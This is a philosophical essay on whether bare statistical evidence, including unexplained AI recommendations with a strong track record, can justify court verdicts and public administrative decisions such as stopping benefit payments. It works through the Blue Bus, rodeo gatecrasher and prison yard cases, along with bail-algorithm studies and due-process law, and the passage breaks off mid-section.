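# Can Purely Statistical AI Recommendations Justify Public Decisions?

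## Statistical evidence, individual evidence and public decisions

Public officials increasingly receive advice from AI systems, some of it without reasons. Suppose such a system advises a benefits officer to stop payments to a named claimant. Over several years, its advice has been right about 95% of the time. The officer has only the advice and this record of accuracy, with no documents from the claimant's file and no facts that distinguish her from other claimants. May the officer stop the payments?

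Since the 1970s, lawyers and philosophers have debated the closely related question of whether a court may decide against someone when its only evidence is a statistic about a group the person belongs to. Many say it may not, however high the number. Whether their reasons also apply to the benefits officer depends on what, if anything, is wrong with such evidence and on how closely her office resembles a court.

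### Groups, cases and thresholds

Statistical evidence is evidence about how often something is true in a group, used to infer whether it is true in one case. The group is the reference class, and the share of it that has the property in question is the base rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) retells an example that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977. A rodeo draws 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness can identify the people who paid. The organizers sue one spectator for the price of a seat. The crowd is the reference class, and the base rate of gatecrashing is 501 in 1,000, so this spectator is slightly more likely than not to owe the money. The evidence is also *bare*, because the organizers offer only the statistic, which does not distinguish this spectator from the 499 who paid. Individualized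 evidence is evidence thought to bear on this person or event in particular, such as testimony from a witness who saw the spectator climb the fence.

A case belongs to many reference classes, and the choice among them can determine the result. In 1991, officers arrested Charles Shonubi at New York's JFK airport with 427.4 grams of heroin in his gut. He had made seven earlier trips. To estimate the total for sentencing, the prosecution's expert used seizures from 117 other Nigerian couriers at JFK and calculated a 99 percent probability that Shonubi had carried at least 2,090.2 grams on those earlier trips. But Shonubi was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and toll collectors presumably smuggle very little. One can exclude that class because toll collecting has no statistical connection with the weight of a courier's load, but several relevant classes remain. Another expert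 objected that novices may carry less than experienced couriers, and nobody had the data to check. An appeals court later vacated the sentence for lack of "specific evidence".

How strong the evidence must be depends on the standard of proof, the level of support that a claim needs before a court may act on it. In ordinary civil suits courts ask for a "preponderance of the evidence", which theorists usually read as a probability above 0.5. "Clear and convincing evidence", the standard for weightier civil matters such as committing someone to a hospital, comes to perhaps 0.75 or 0.8, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt to somewhere around 0.9 or 0.95. One way to derive such figures is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. A court should then convict only if

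P(guilt) / (1 − P(guilt)) > cost of convicting an innocent person / cost of acquitting a guilty one.

If a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil suit, it is 0.5.

These readings are controversial. Judges rarely put a number on reasonable doubt, and one American appeals court warned in 1988 that attempts to define it only "muddy the water". Some theorists think a court should look for the best explanation of the evidence, not a probability. Others think it needs knowledge, or needs to rule out every relevant way it could be wrong. The rodeo is one reason for their doubts. With a probability of 0.501, the organizers would meet the civil threshold against any spectator, including the 499 who paid, but few people think they should win.

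### Why the line is hard to draw

In *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical and Individualized Evidence*, Bolinger (2021) contrasts two reasons for believing that Alex is guilty. It may be acceptable to believe this on the word of an eyewitness who is 80 percent likely to be accurate. It does not seem acceptable to believe it because 80 percent of a group that includes Alex are guilty, even though the figure is the same.

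It is hard to explain the difference by saying that the witness talks about Alex while the statistic concerns other people, because trusting the witness also depends on a generalization about witnesses. As Chiao (2023) points out in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, courts call eyewitnesses because people can usually recognize a face, remember it and report it correctly. The same problem arises with a fingerprint, which an expert can present as a link to one person or as the probability of finding another match in a given population.

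In 1986 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed a causal test, under which evidence is individualized if it exists because of what the defendant did. A witness remembers seeing someone climb the fence because that person climbed it. Chiao repeats an objection that also applies to the rodeo. If this spectator had paid, the count would have shown 500 payers instead of 499, so the statistic also depends a little on what the spectator did. Liu and Liang (2020) go further, arguing that "pure" statistical evidence can be as individualized as the evidence usually called individualized. They argue that what two people say to each other may seem more direct evidence of a relationship than their standing side by side, but only because it makes the relationship more probable.

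Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) concede most of this in the newest defense of the distinction, *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*. They accept that all evidence relies on generalizations, but they call evidence case-specific if it helps to tie the defendant to one particular crime, with its own time and place, and not merely to a type of crime. They use the real case of two Hmong brothers prosecuted for drug offenses in Minneapolis, where police data linked 95 percent of smuggling cases to people of Hmong ancestry, who made up 6 percent of the population. Dividing one figure by the other suggests that the brothers' ancestry should multiply the odds of guilt by about 15. If a package of drugs sent to their address had already made guilt as likely as not, taking their ancestry into account would raise the probability above 90 percent.

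Di Bello and colleagues reject the multiplication because the 95 percent describes smuggling cases in general, whereas the calculation needs the probability that whoever committed *this* offense would be Hmong. The mix of offenders varies with the place, method and timing of the offense, so nobody knows that probability. They consider the reply that the general figure is the best estimate available, and answer by comparing it to the testimony of an eyewitness when we know neither the lighting nor the distance. In that case, they argue, we should admit that we cannot tell what the testimony is worth.

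This is a good objection to ethnic and criminal profiles, but a weaker one to the rodeo evidence, which Di Bello and colleagues explicitly exclude from their definition of profiling. Being in that crowd on that day is a fact about a particular time and place, so their test might even count the gatecrashing statistic as case-specific. The word "individualized" is therefore still imprecise, though people apply it to clear cases with some confidence.

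### Two bail decisions

Chiao brings the difficulty closer to public administration by imagining two bail hearings. In "statistical bail", a tool uses an arrestee's age, sex and alleged crime to calculate how likely that person is to miss a court date or offend before trial. The judge defers to the tool and orders detention. In "judge bail", there is no tool. The judge considers the arrestee's age, sex, demeanor, alleged crime, criminal record, lack of a steady job and substance abuse, and orders detention.

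The judge in the second hearing takes more facts into account, and the hearing feels more individual, but each fact matters only because of what the judge believes about people with that record or habit. Adding facts narrows the reference class, but the judge still relies on one. Chiao notes that the tool has the advantage of generalizations tested against data, while the judge's come from personal experience.

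Real magistrates are fairly predictable. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail cases in Harris County, Texas. They fitted small decision trees to the rulings of each of 21 magistrates. These trees are in effect flowcharts of at most five successive questions about matters such as age, pending cases and earlier revocations. For most magistrates, the trees matched between 75 and 100 percent of the rulings. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had first set aside the rulings that no good tree could predict, which made up 2 to 33 percent of a magistrate's cases. Magistrates also refused release without cash bail 82.5 percent of the time across the whole dataset, so a rule that always predicted refusal would already be right most of the time.

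The researchers read the records for a sample of the rulings they had set aside. Every ruling in the sample was explained by an error in the forms, a charge from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned and the database lacked. Defenders of individual judgment have details of that last kind in mind. But leaving room for such details may also allow a lot of inconsistency. Similar cases got the same ruling 76 percent of the time from the same magistrate, but only about 55 percent of the time from different magistrates.

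Bail also differs from a verdict in what the judge has to find out. A verdict depends on whether the defendant did something, and probability enters because the court is unsure. Chiao observes that a bail decision is about the risk itself. Di Bello and colleagues suggest that people object less to profiles at bail hearings partly because the judge is assessing the chance of any future offense and need not identify a particular one.

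A tool's track record, meaning a scored history of its past outputs against what happened, can also be mistaken for evidence about an individual case. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, revisits the psychologist Paul Meehl's comparison of statistical rules with clinicians' judgment and argues that the rules win almost by definition once we score decisions only on average. Similarly, the benefits officer can learn from a record of 95 in 100 how often she would be right if she always followed the system, but not whether it is wrong about this claimant.

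### Correct, fair and legitimate

A public decision may need, among other things, to be probably right. Chiao thinks accuracy always counts in a decision's favor, though other values can outweigh it. This seems hard to deny, because an officer who wrongly stops a payment has harmed someone, however good the procedure was.

Fair treatment of the person affected is a separate matter. It includes treating like cases alike, which the Harris County magistrates did not reliably do, and giving people a way to present the relevant facts. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes an assessor for a state care program who filled in a form's field for foot problems by entering that an amputee had none.

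Their main subject is legitimacy, a public body's moral right to make and enforce a decision, which is distinct from whether the decision is correct. They borrow a distinction between two kinds of arbitrary decision. In the first, officials apply their rules inconsistently, which software can fix. In the second, officials consistently apply a rule that has no good reason behind it, like a coach who picks a track team by the color of the runners' sneakers. Unlike the coach's rule, a system with a strong track record produces outputs that correlate with the outcome of interest. It is a further question whether that correlation is a reason the state can give to the person affected. This question leads to the publicity requirement, under which members of the public must be able to determine whether they are being governed legitimately.

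Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that institutions seldom leave important decisions to one person's unexplained judgment. Because individuals are inscrutable and prone to error, institutions require officials to follow rules and give reasons, and they let people appeal. On their view, defenders of automation therefore make the wrong comparison when they answer that human minds are black boxes too. Government has a special duty to provide such safeguards because people who lose before it usually cannot go to a competitor.

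### Who gets a hearing

The protection needed varies between public decisions. American law's standard way of dividing these decisions comes from two disputes over property taxes in Denver.

In the earlier case, the city had paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of the land along it. The owners had thirty days to object in writing, and the city promised that the council would hear their objections. Wolfe Londoner and others filed many complaints, including that some lots had gained less from the paving than the city was charging. The council met in a special session without notifying them, resolved that nobody had objected to the way the cost was divided, and confirmed the charges. Moody (1908), writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Londoner v. City and County of Denver*, held the assessment void. Written objections were not enough, and at some point before the tax became final,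 the owners had to be able to support their objections "by argument however brief" and, if need be, by informal proof. The same opinion allowed the city to order the paving itself without hearing the owners.

A few years later, two state boards raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. A company that owned land there sued because it had been given no chance to be heard first, and it lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in Londoner's case, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct voice in adopting it, and that their protection lies in "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". He distinguished Londoner's case because it had concerned a small number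 of owners who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

The paving charge was an individual determination, a decision about a named person or body that depends on facts about them. The 40 percent increase was a general policy decision, which sets a rule or course of action for many people at once. The Constitution requires notice and a real chance to argue for an individual determination of this kind, but it requires no individual hearing for a general policy, and those affected must rely on politics. Chiao finds a roughly similar division in the use of statistics. Courts routinely consider figures about a statute's effects when they review it, and the use of statistics is controversial only when a court applies a rule to one party.

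An agency that adopts an AI system is making policy and, by Holmes's reasoning, need not hear every future claimant. But when the agency uses the system to stop one woman's payments, her case is much more like Londoner's. It is less clear what she could argue. Londoner could say that his lot had gained too little from the paving. She can present facts of her own, but if she learns only that the system is usually right, she has no stated reason to dispute.

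### The argument by analogy

The case against the benefits officer can now be set out in three premises.

1. Bare statistical evidence cannot justify a verdict against a person, however high the probability.
2. An AI recommendation that comes with no reasons specific to the case is bare statistical evidence.
3. Public decisions are like verdicts in whatever respect makes bare statistics insufficient for a verdict.

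It would follow that such a recommendation cannot by itself justify a public decision, however good its track record. The idea behind the first two premises is that showing something to be true of many people just like you does not show it to be true of you. Chiao traces much of the unease about algorithms in court to this idea, though he ends up unpersuaded by it. Extending the argument from courts to government at large also requires the third premise.

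The following cases challenge each premise. The unidentified bus, the prison yard and convictions on DNA matches test whether statistics alone are unfit for verdicts. Refusing them also has drawbacks. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man on death row in Georgia offered an analysis showing that killers of white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than killers of Black victims. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that, even if the analysis was sound, it did not show that any official had discriminated against *him*.

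Risk scores in criminal courts raise the question of whether software output is bare statistics. Chiao treats machine-learning systems as pattern-matchers that predict from what was true in similar cases. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) argue in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* that statistical evidence from software may suffice as individualized evidence in some DNA cases.

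The claim that other public decisions are like verdicts is probably the weakest of the three, and how similar they are depends on the decision. Officials who cancel a research grant act against a named recipient, as a court does. But officials who issue a hurricane warning accuse nobody, and a cabinet that follows an AI system's policy advice may be setting a rule for a whole country.

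## The unidentified bus: does a statistic track the truth of the case?

The best-known example for the premise that bare statistics cannot justify a verdict comes from a minor road accident. At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, toward Winthrop Highlands. A bus came toward her at about forty miles an hour and forced her to the right, where she hit a parked car. The bus did not stop, and she could describe it only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, a bus company. The company conceded that if the bus was its own, a jury could decide whether the driver had been negligent, so the remaining question was whether the bus belonged to Rapid Transit.

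### What Smith could prove

Rapid Transit had the sole franchise to run buses on Main Street. Another line operated in Winthrop, but not on that street. Rapid Transit's timetable had buses leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:10, 12:45, 1:15 and 2:15, each taking thirty minutes to reach Maverick Square via Main Street. The 12:45 should therefore have been on the road at one o'clock, going the same way as the bus Smith met.

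The trial judge directed a verdict for the company without letting the jury decide, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the ruling in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). Justice Spalding wrote that the ownership of the bus was "a matter of conjecture", since a private or chartered bus could also have used the street. In his view, the mathematical chances perhaps somewhat favored Smith, but that was not enough. He gave two examples from an earlier case. If colored cars made this year outnumber black ones, a jury still may not find that an undescribed new car was colored. Although only a minority of men die of cancer, a jury may not conclude from this that a particular man died of something else. Under the court's definition, a party proves a claim by a preponderance of the evidence only if the evidence produces "actual belief" in the claim, even if some doubts remain.

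The opinion contains no percentage, although later writers treat it as a ruling about statistics. It reports no estimate of how many chartered buses used Main Street at night, and no testimony from the driver of the 12:45. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft book chapter about generalizations, says the court demanded "direct" evidence, but the opinion does not use that word. Smith's evidence was also more than a market share. The route, the hour and the direction of travel all concerned that street on that night, so the test that Di Bello and colleagues propose might count it as case-specific.

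The version that philosophers discuss, usually called Blue Bus, removes these details. A bus injures someone who cannot identify it. The Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the buses in town (the figure varies between authors, from 65 to 90 percent), and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. No one disputes that the driver was negligent or how serious the injury was. A civil claim is usually thought to need a probability of just over 0.5, so anyone who would still refuse to make Blue pay seems to need a reason other than low probability.

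The simplified case leaves out any timetable or chartered bus, and the reason the plaintiff has no other evidence. Blue offers no defense, although a real company could at least say where its buses were. The case also omits how the accident happened, which can change the probability considerably.

### Two kinds of 80 percent

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells gave mock jurors a similar case. Mrs. Prob, who was color-blind, was suing over the death of her dog, which a swerving bus had hit on a county road. Only two companies used the road, Blue Bus and Grey Bus. Some participants read that Blue Bus accounted for 80 percent of the traffic. Others read that an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes' drive away had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and that records showed his entries were right 80 percent of the time.

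Both groups estimated, on average, about an 80 percent chance that Blue Bus was responsible. But only 8.2 percent of the participants who read about the traffic found the company liable, compared with 67.1 percent of those who read about the attendant. This counts against the simple model in which jurors estimate a probability and check whether it is above a threshold.

Wells suggested that people disregard evidence if they would judge it equally accurate whatever had happened. The traffic figure is correct whichever bus killed the dog, whereas the attendant's entry was wrong if the bus was grey.

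Wells also tested a case with tire tracks, and Tripp (2010) reproduces a version of it in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*. An investigator compares tire tracks from the dog with the ten buses in each fleet. They match 80 percent of Blue's buses and 20 percent of Grey's. Participants again put the probability at about 80 percent but tended not to find Blue Bus liable. But they tended to find it liable when the investigator instead said that his technique was right 80 percent of the time and that he believed a blue bus was responsible. This difference is odd because the tire tracks are physical evidence from the accident itself.

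Tripp reports that Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé replicated the original effect in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (1999) and added a version in which a computer program, instead of a human witness, concluded that Blue Bus was responsible. Participants accepted the program's conclusion as readily as a person's. People may therefore treat an AI recommendation about a particular case more like the weigh attendant's testimony than like the traffic share, even if the AI works entirely by statistics.

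Niedermeier and colleagues also found evidence against Wells's explanation and some support for the alternative that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine that the other company was responsible. Fewer participants found Blue Bus liable after an expert admitted under cross-examination that a grey bus could have been responsible, although their probability estimates did not change. But participants' ratings of how easily they could imagine this explained only part of the difference in verdicts.

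The reluctance also seems to fade when the probability is high enough. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, cites a 1996 experiment by Wright and colleagues in which the effect largely disappeared at 99.9 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reject bare statistics as a kind of evidence, however high the probability.

### How firm is the number?

Some theorists think a verdict needs only a high enough probability. *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* (Krauss 2020) argues that statistical evidence alone should be sufficient for a civil ruling and even a criminal conviction. Theorists who hold this view can still accept that Smith deserved to lose, on the grounds that her evidence was too thin to establish a high probability. They can add that our doubts about real cases like hers affect how we react to the tidier Blue Bus hypothetical.

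One such doubt is about which reference class to use. Blue's 80 percent is its share of the buses in town, but the accident happened on one street after midnight. If Blue ran only 30 percent of the buses on that street at that hour, Red would be the more likely owner. We could narrow the class further by direction of travel, speed and weather, and each step might change the figure. Eventually the class would contain only the bus that hit the plaintiff, for which there is no statistic.

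Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, argues that narrowing a class to a single member defeats its purpose, because a class is informative only if it is general. He also objects to treating all members of a class alike. Suppose that 96 percent of the women at a company suffer discrimination and that the standard of proof is 95 percent. A court that relied on the figure alone would have to find for every woman who sued, including any of the 4 percent who suffered none. If the figure were 94 percent, the court would have to find against them all. Kotsoglou concludes that whether to require specific evidence is a political choice that depends on how much a legal system values individual autonomy.

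Chiao replies that if having several reference classes to choose from ruled out drawing conclusions, courts could not draw any, because they must also choose which features of a case matter when they compare it with precedents. That seems right, but it does not make every class equally good. A court can ask whether a party chose the town-wide figure because it was relevant or because it was easy to get.

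Even within the right reference class, a company's share of the buses is not automatically the probability that it is to blame. *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference*, an unpublished draft, compares Blue Bus to a case in which either Annie, who owns 80 pens, or Bob, who owns 20, has scribbled all over a library book. Annie is not therefore 80 percent likely to be guilty, because the culprit decided to scribble first and then picked up a pen. With no other evidence, the probability is 0.5 for each. The same would be true of the buses if the crash were a murder plot by one company's chief executive. A murder plot is far-fetched, but a company that hires incompetent drivers or neglects its brakes also does so before any particular bus crashes.

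The draft then works through a version in which the smaller company is the likelier culprit. Suppose that exactly one company has a reckless policy, which gives each of its buses a 5 percent chance of crashing, and that before the crash each company was equally likely to be the one. Exactly one bus crashes. With 80 buses, the probability of exactly one crash is

80 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷⁹ ≈ 0.07

and with 20 buses it is

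20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38.

The probability that Blue was responsible is therefore 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.38), or about 0.16. If Blue had the policy, we would expect about four crashes. If the policy gives each bus only a 1 percent chance of crashing, the same calculation puts the probability that Blue was responsible at nearly 0.7. It is the familiar 0.8 if both companies have the policy and every bus carries the same risk.

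According to the draft, this explains why a court may accept a similar figure about a defective part. In an example modeled on a real case, *Kramer v. Weedhopper*, an airplane crashes because a faulty bolt snaps. One manufacturer supplied 90 percent of the bolts. Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Any bolt can have a flaw, even one from a well-run factory, so 0.9 is a reasonable estimate of the probability that this manufacturer supplied the faulty bolt.

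This is a good warning about real cases, but it does not fully explain the reluctance. Wells's mock jurors themselves put the probability at 80 percent and still declined to find Blue Bus liable. Even if we stipulate that every bus carries the same risk, many people would probably still hesitate. The draft concedes that the puzzle remains in other examples where the high probability is not in doubt.

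### What the evidence depends on

Even if the probability is 0.8, Thomson's causal test gives a reason not to act on it, because nothing in the accident produced Blue's share of the buses. The Blue Bus case therefore fits her account better than the rodeo case does, because the number of people who paid for the rodeo depended slightly on whether the defendant had paid.

We can easily change the example so that the objection returns. Suppose repair records show that Blue's buses caused 80 of last year's 100 unidentified collisions, but not which ones. If Red had caused this plaintiff's collision, Blue's recorded total would have been 79. So the figure is 80 partly because Blue's driver caused her collision. Yet it seems no more individualized than Blue's share of the traffic.

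The tire tracks raise the opposite difficulty. The bus made them, so they should pass Thomson's test, but Wells's participants were reluctant to rely on them. The test is also hard to apply in practice, because a court can be sure that a blue bus caused a witness to report one only if it has already decided that the witness is right.

In 2012 the legal theorists David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed testing whether a belief has counterfactual sensitivity, meaning that the believer would probably not have held it if it were false. If a red bus had hit the plaintiff, Blue would still have run 80 percent of the buses, and a court relying on that figure would still have blamed Blue. A witness, by contrast, would probably have reported a red bus. The repair records fail this test, as they should, because a court would draw the same conclusion from 79 collisions as from 80.

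Enoch and colleagues use lotteries to make the idea plausible. You hold a ticket with a tiny chance of winning, and the draw has taken place. If you have not seen the result, most people would say you do not know that you lost. If you have read the winning number in a newspaper, they would say you do know, even if a misprint is exactly as likely as winning was. Had you won, the newspaper would almost certainly have printed your number, but your odds of winning would have been the same.

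Their account still has trouble explaining why people distrust the tire tracks. Suppose the tracks match eight of Blue's ten buses and two of Grey's ten. The other eight grey buses would have left different tracks, so if a grey bus had killed the dog, the investigator would probably have found evidence against Grey. A belief based on the tracks is therefore counterfactually sensitive, roughly as a belief based on the attendant's log is. If people are right to distrust the tracks, counterfactual sensitivity cannot be the whole explanation, though they may be wrong to distrust them.

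### What careful driving is worth

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher deny that a court should refuse to act on the traffic share just because it would not *know* that Blue was responsible. They hold that knowledge requires counterfactual sensitivity, but they don't think a verdict has to be knowledge. Insisting on knowledge for its own sake would mean accepting more wrong verdicts, and they call this insistence "knowledge fetishism".

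Other philosophers do require knowledge or normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would need a special explanation. A witness's mistake would need one. But if you relied on Blue's share of the buses and were wrong, "you took a gamble and you lost", as a post on the Oxford University Press blog puts it, and no special explanation is needed.

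Enoch and colleagues rest their legal argument on incentives instead. The law should give people a reason to behave well by making their liability depend on what they do. If liability follows market share, careful driving protects a company less, because the company may have to pay for an accident that its drivers did not cause. A court that relies on evidence with counterfactual sensitivity avoids this problem, since a careful company would probably not have had such evidence against it. Enoch and colleagues would accept statistical evidence if someone could remove its effect on incentives.

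Suppose there are ten unidentified crashes a year, eight by Blue and two by Red, and the company with most of the buses always pays. Blue pays for all ten, and however good its drivers are, it cannot avoid paying for Red's two. But it still benefits from driving carefully, because preventing four of its own crashes saves it four payments, the same number it would save if courts could identify every bus. Red pays for nothing, so the rule gives it no financial reason to be careful.

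The incentive argument therefore explains what is wrong with letting Red off better than it explains what is wrong with charging Blue. It would be stronger where a person's good conduct does not affect whether there is a case against her. For example, if an office stops a claimant's payments because of the group she belongs to, her honesty does not protect her.

If courts instead dismiss all ten lawsuits, neither company pays for its unidentified crashes, and both have less reason to make their buses easy to identify. Chiao questions how large the effect on incentives would be. Many people do not know how courts use evidence, or do not expect to end up in court, and they have moral and social reasons to obey the law anyway. He suggests that parties who are often in court and have regular legal advice may respond differently. Bus companies are probably in this group, so the argument about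 incentives may apply better to them than to most people.

### Scoring the rule over many cases

Chiao's main objection is that counterfactual sensitivity considers only one alternative, the closest situation in which the belief would have been false, and the belief either passes or fails. But a kind of evidence can pass in one case and still mislead courts in many others. Chiao proposes judging evidence by how well it tracks the truth over many cases, as doctors judge a medical test.

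The true positive rate of such a test is the share of real cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-cases it flags. In Chiao's example, these rates are 90 percent and 20 percent. He applies the test to 1,000 people, first with a base rate of 10 percent and then with a base rate of 30 percent.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 100 | 300 |
| Real cases flagged | 90 | 270 |
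| Real cases missed | 10 | 30 |
| Non-cases wrongly flagged | 180 | 140 |
| Non-cases cleared | 720 | 560 |
| Share of flags that are right | 33% | 66% |
| Share of clearances that are right | 99% | 95% |

The test is the same in both columns, but with the lower base rate two out of three flags are wrong, because there are many more non-cases for the test to flag by mistake. To know how far to trust a flag, we need the base rate as well as the test's own rates. Chiao takes this as a reason for courts to consider base rates, which counterfactual sensitivity leaves out.

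We can score "always blame Blue" in the same way. Out of 100 unidentified accidents, Blue caused 80 and Red caused 20. The rule correctly blames Blue for all 80 of its accidents, so its true positive rate is 1, but it also blames Blue for all 20 of Red's, so its false positive rate is 1 too. The ROC curve, a standard way to compare tests, plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. A perfect test is in the top left corner, and a test that guesses at random is somewhere on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. "Always blame Blue" is at the top right end of that diagonal.

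Wells's weigh attendant does much better than the rule. In Tripp's version of the case, he logs 80 percent of blue buses and 20 percent of grey ones as blue. If equal numbers of each pass his station, an entry of "blue bus" is right 80 percent of the time, as often as the rule is right to blame Blue. But his entry depends on which bus passed, while the rule always blames Blue. Long-run scoring therefore captures much of the difference that counterfactual sensitivity was meant to capture.

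Chiao recognizes the problem and answers that a false positive rate depends on whom we count. If investigators first suspected every bus company in the Boston area, the rule "blame the company with the franchise on that street" would clear nearly all of them, so its false positive rate would be low. In the real case, the franchise did make it less likely that the bus belonged to the other line in Winthrop. Chiao rightly adds that we shouldn't credit a rule for clearing people nobody seriously suspected. Once only Blue and Red are left, the traffic share doesn't help further to distinguish them.

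A defender of the statistic can still point out that courts would be right in 80 of the 100 cases if they always made Blue pay, and in only 20 if they always refused. If wrongly making Blue pay is as bad as wrongly refusing to, as many people think it is in a civil suit, this is a strong argument for making Blue pay. Someone who disagrees has to explain why it matters that all 20 mistakes are at Blue's expense, or why a court should care about the individual case in a way that the total does not reflect.

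The benefits officer faces the same question about her system's record of being right 95 percent of the time. Suppose that 95 of every 100 claimants she sees are ineligible. A program that always recommended stopping payments would match that record, but like "always blame Blue," it would have both rates equal to 1. Suppose instead that half the claimants are ineligible, and that the system flags 95 percent of the ineligible claimants and 5 percent of the eligible ones. Its recommendations to stop payments would still be right 95 percent of the time, but if this claimant had been eligible, the system would probably have recommended paying her.

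A recommendation without reasons is therefore not necessarily bare statistical evidence like a market share. The officer cannot tell from the 95 percent figure alone which kind of system she has. She would need to know both rates, preferably for claimants like this one, because a system that rarely flags eligible people in general may often flag eligible people in this claimant's circumstances.

### The injured person's claim

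Most of these arguments are about whether it is fair to make Blue pay, but Ross asks about fairness to the person the bus hit. If bare statistics are never enough, then everyone in her position goes without compensation, however clear it is that someone wronged them. Ross uses the term "epistemic gap" for situations where someone has wrongfully caused harm and we can list the possible culprits, but the victim cannot use ordinary evidence to show which of them did it.

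Courts have sometimes filled gaps like this with statistics. In the mid-twentieth century, several companies made DES, a synthetic estrogen for preventing miscarriages. Decades later, the drug turned out to cause cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. The daughters could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a California court developed a rule that made negligent manufacturers liable in proportion to their market shares.

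British courts faced a related problem with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Many victims had breathed in asbestos while working for several negligent employers, and a popular theory at the time was that a single fiber could cause the disease. Starting with *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the courts allowed a worker to recover in full from any employer who had materially increased the risk, and that employer could then recover shares from the others. Lord Bingham thought that any injustice to an employer was "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim". Ross acknowledges that lawyers disagree about how to interpret these decisions.

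He would treat Blue Bus similarly, dividing the damages by market share. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* notes how unusual this would be. If a plaintiff has suffered $1,000 of damage, courts normally award her the full amount when the defendant is responsible with probability 0.51 and nothing when the probability is 0.49. A statistician might instead award her $800 against a company that is 80 percent likely to be responsible.

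In Ross's example, Blue's share is 65 percent and Red's is 35 percent. If the court dismisses the case, the victim bears the full loss. If the companies pay in proportion to their shares, Red pays 35 percent of the loss when Blue was responsible, and Blue pays 65 percent when Red was. Either mistake is smaller than leaving the victim with nothing, and over many accidents each company pays for about as much harm as it causes.

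For a single accident, though, Ross's measure favors making Blue pay everything. If the companies split the damages, the wrong one pays on average 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.65, or about 46 percent of them. If Blue pays everything, the average is only 35 percent. The case for splitting therefore rests mostly on the results over many accidents and on not letting one company pay for everything.

Ross points out an important difference between Blue Bus and the cases about drugs and asbestos. In those cases all the manufacturers and employers had been negligent, even if only one of them had harmed a given plaintiff, whereas Red's drivers may have done nothing wrong. Ross answers that if both companies run similar risks, sharing the cost reflects the risk each poses to the public, and a company with better safety standards can produce evidence of them. He adds that the companies could easily fit their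 buses with trackers. If they choose not to, they are partly responsible for the lack of evidence, and it is fairer for them to bear the cost than for the pedestrian to bear it.

Ross also describes a case closer to what happened to Smith. The Monopoly Bus Company runs the only regular service on a route, and camera records show that just 1 in 10,000 buses in the area belongs to a private owner. The evidence still lacks counterfactual sensitivity, because it would have been the same if a private bus had caused the accident. But it seems much more acceptable to make the company pay. Ross thinks this case differs from Blue Bus only in degree. Rapid Transit also had a monopoly on Main Street, but Smith had no figure for how rarely other buses used it.

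One might object that the government or the industry should compensate people in her position. Ross replies that a court cannot create such a scheme and must decide between the parties as things stand.

His argument is harder to apply to the benefits officer. The bus companies could have kept better records, and one of them injured someone who is waiting for compensation. The claimant has no fleet to track, and no injured person goes without compensation if the officer waits. Most importantly, the officer can probably get more evidence by opening the claimant's file.

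## The prison yard: why 99 percent may not be enough to convict

Blue Bus is a civil case, where a mistaken verdict makes the wrong company pay. Philosophers use a case with a much higher probability to ask whether a statistic could ever justify punishment. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when ninety-nine of them carry out a planned attack on a guard. The remaining prisoner takes no part and could not have stopped it. Security footage shows him standing apart, but it is too grainy to identify anyone, and no other evidence distinguishes the hundred men. Prosecutors charge one of them, whom Gardiner calls Ryan in *Legal Evidence and Knowledge*. The probability that he joined the attack is 0.99, well above the 0.9 or 0.95 that theorists usually think proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires.

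Most philosophers who discuss the case would acquit Ryan. Yet many of them would accept a conviction on evidence that makes his guilt less probable than the footage does. In Gardiner's companion case, only ten of the hundred prisoners attack, and a second guard, watching from far away, believes he saw Ryan among them. Eyewitnesses are often unreliable, so Ryan may well be less likely to be guilty in this case than in the original one. Gardiner still thinks the guard's testimony is the kind of evidence that could support a conviction.

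### Trying all hundred

The prison yard case goes back to an example that the legal scholar Charles Nesson published in 1979. It closely resembles L. Jonathan Cohen's gatecrasher case, in which 499 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo had paid. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (Schauer, 2021) reprints the paragraph in which Cohen called it "manifestly unjust" for the defendant to lose when there was an agreed probability of 0.499 that he had paid.

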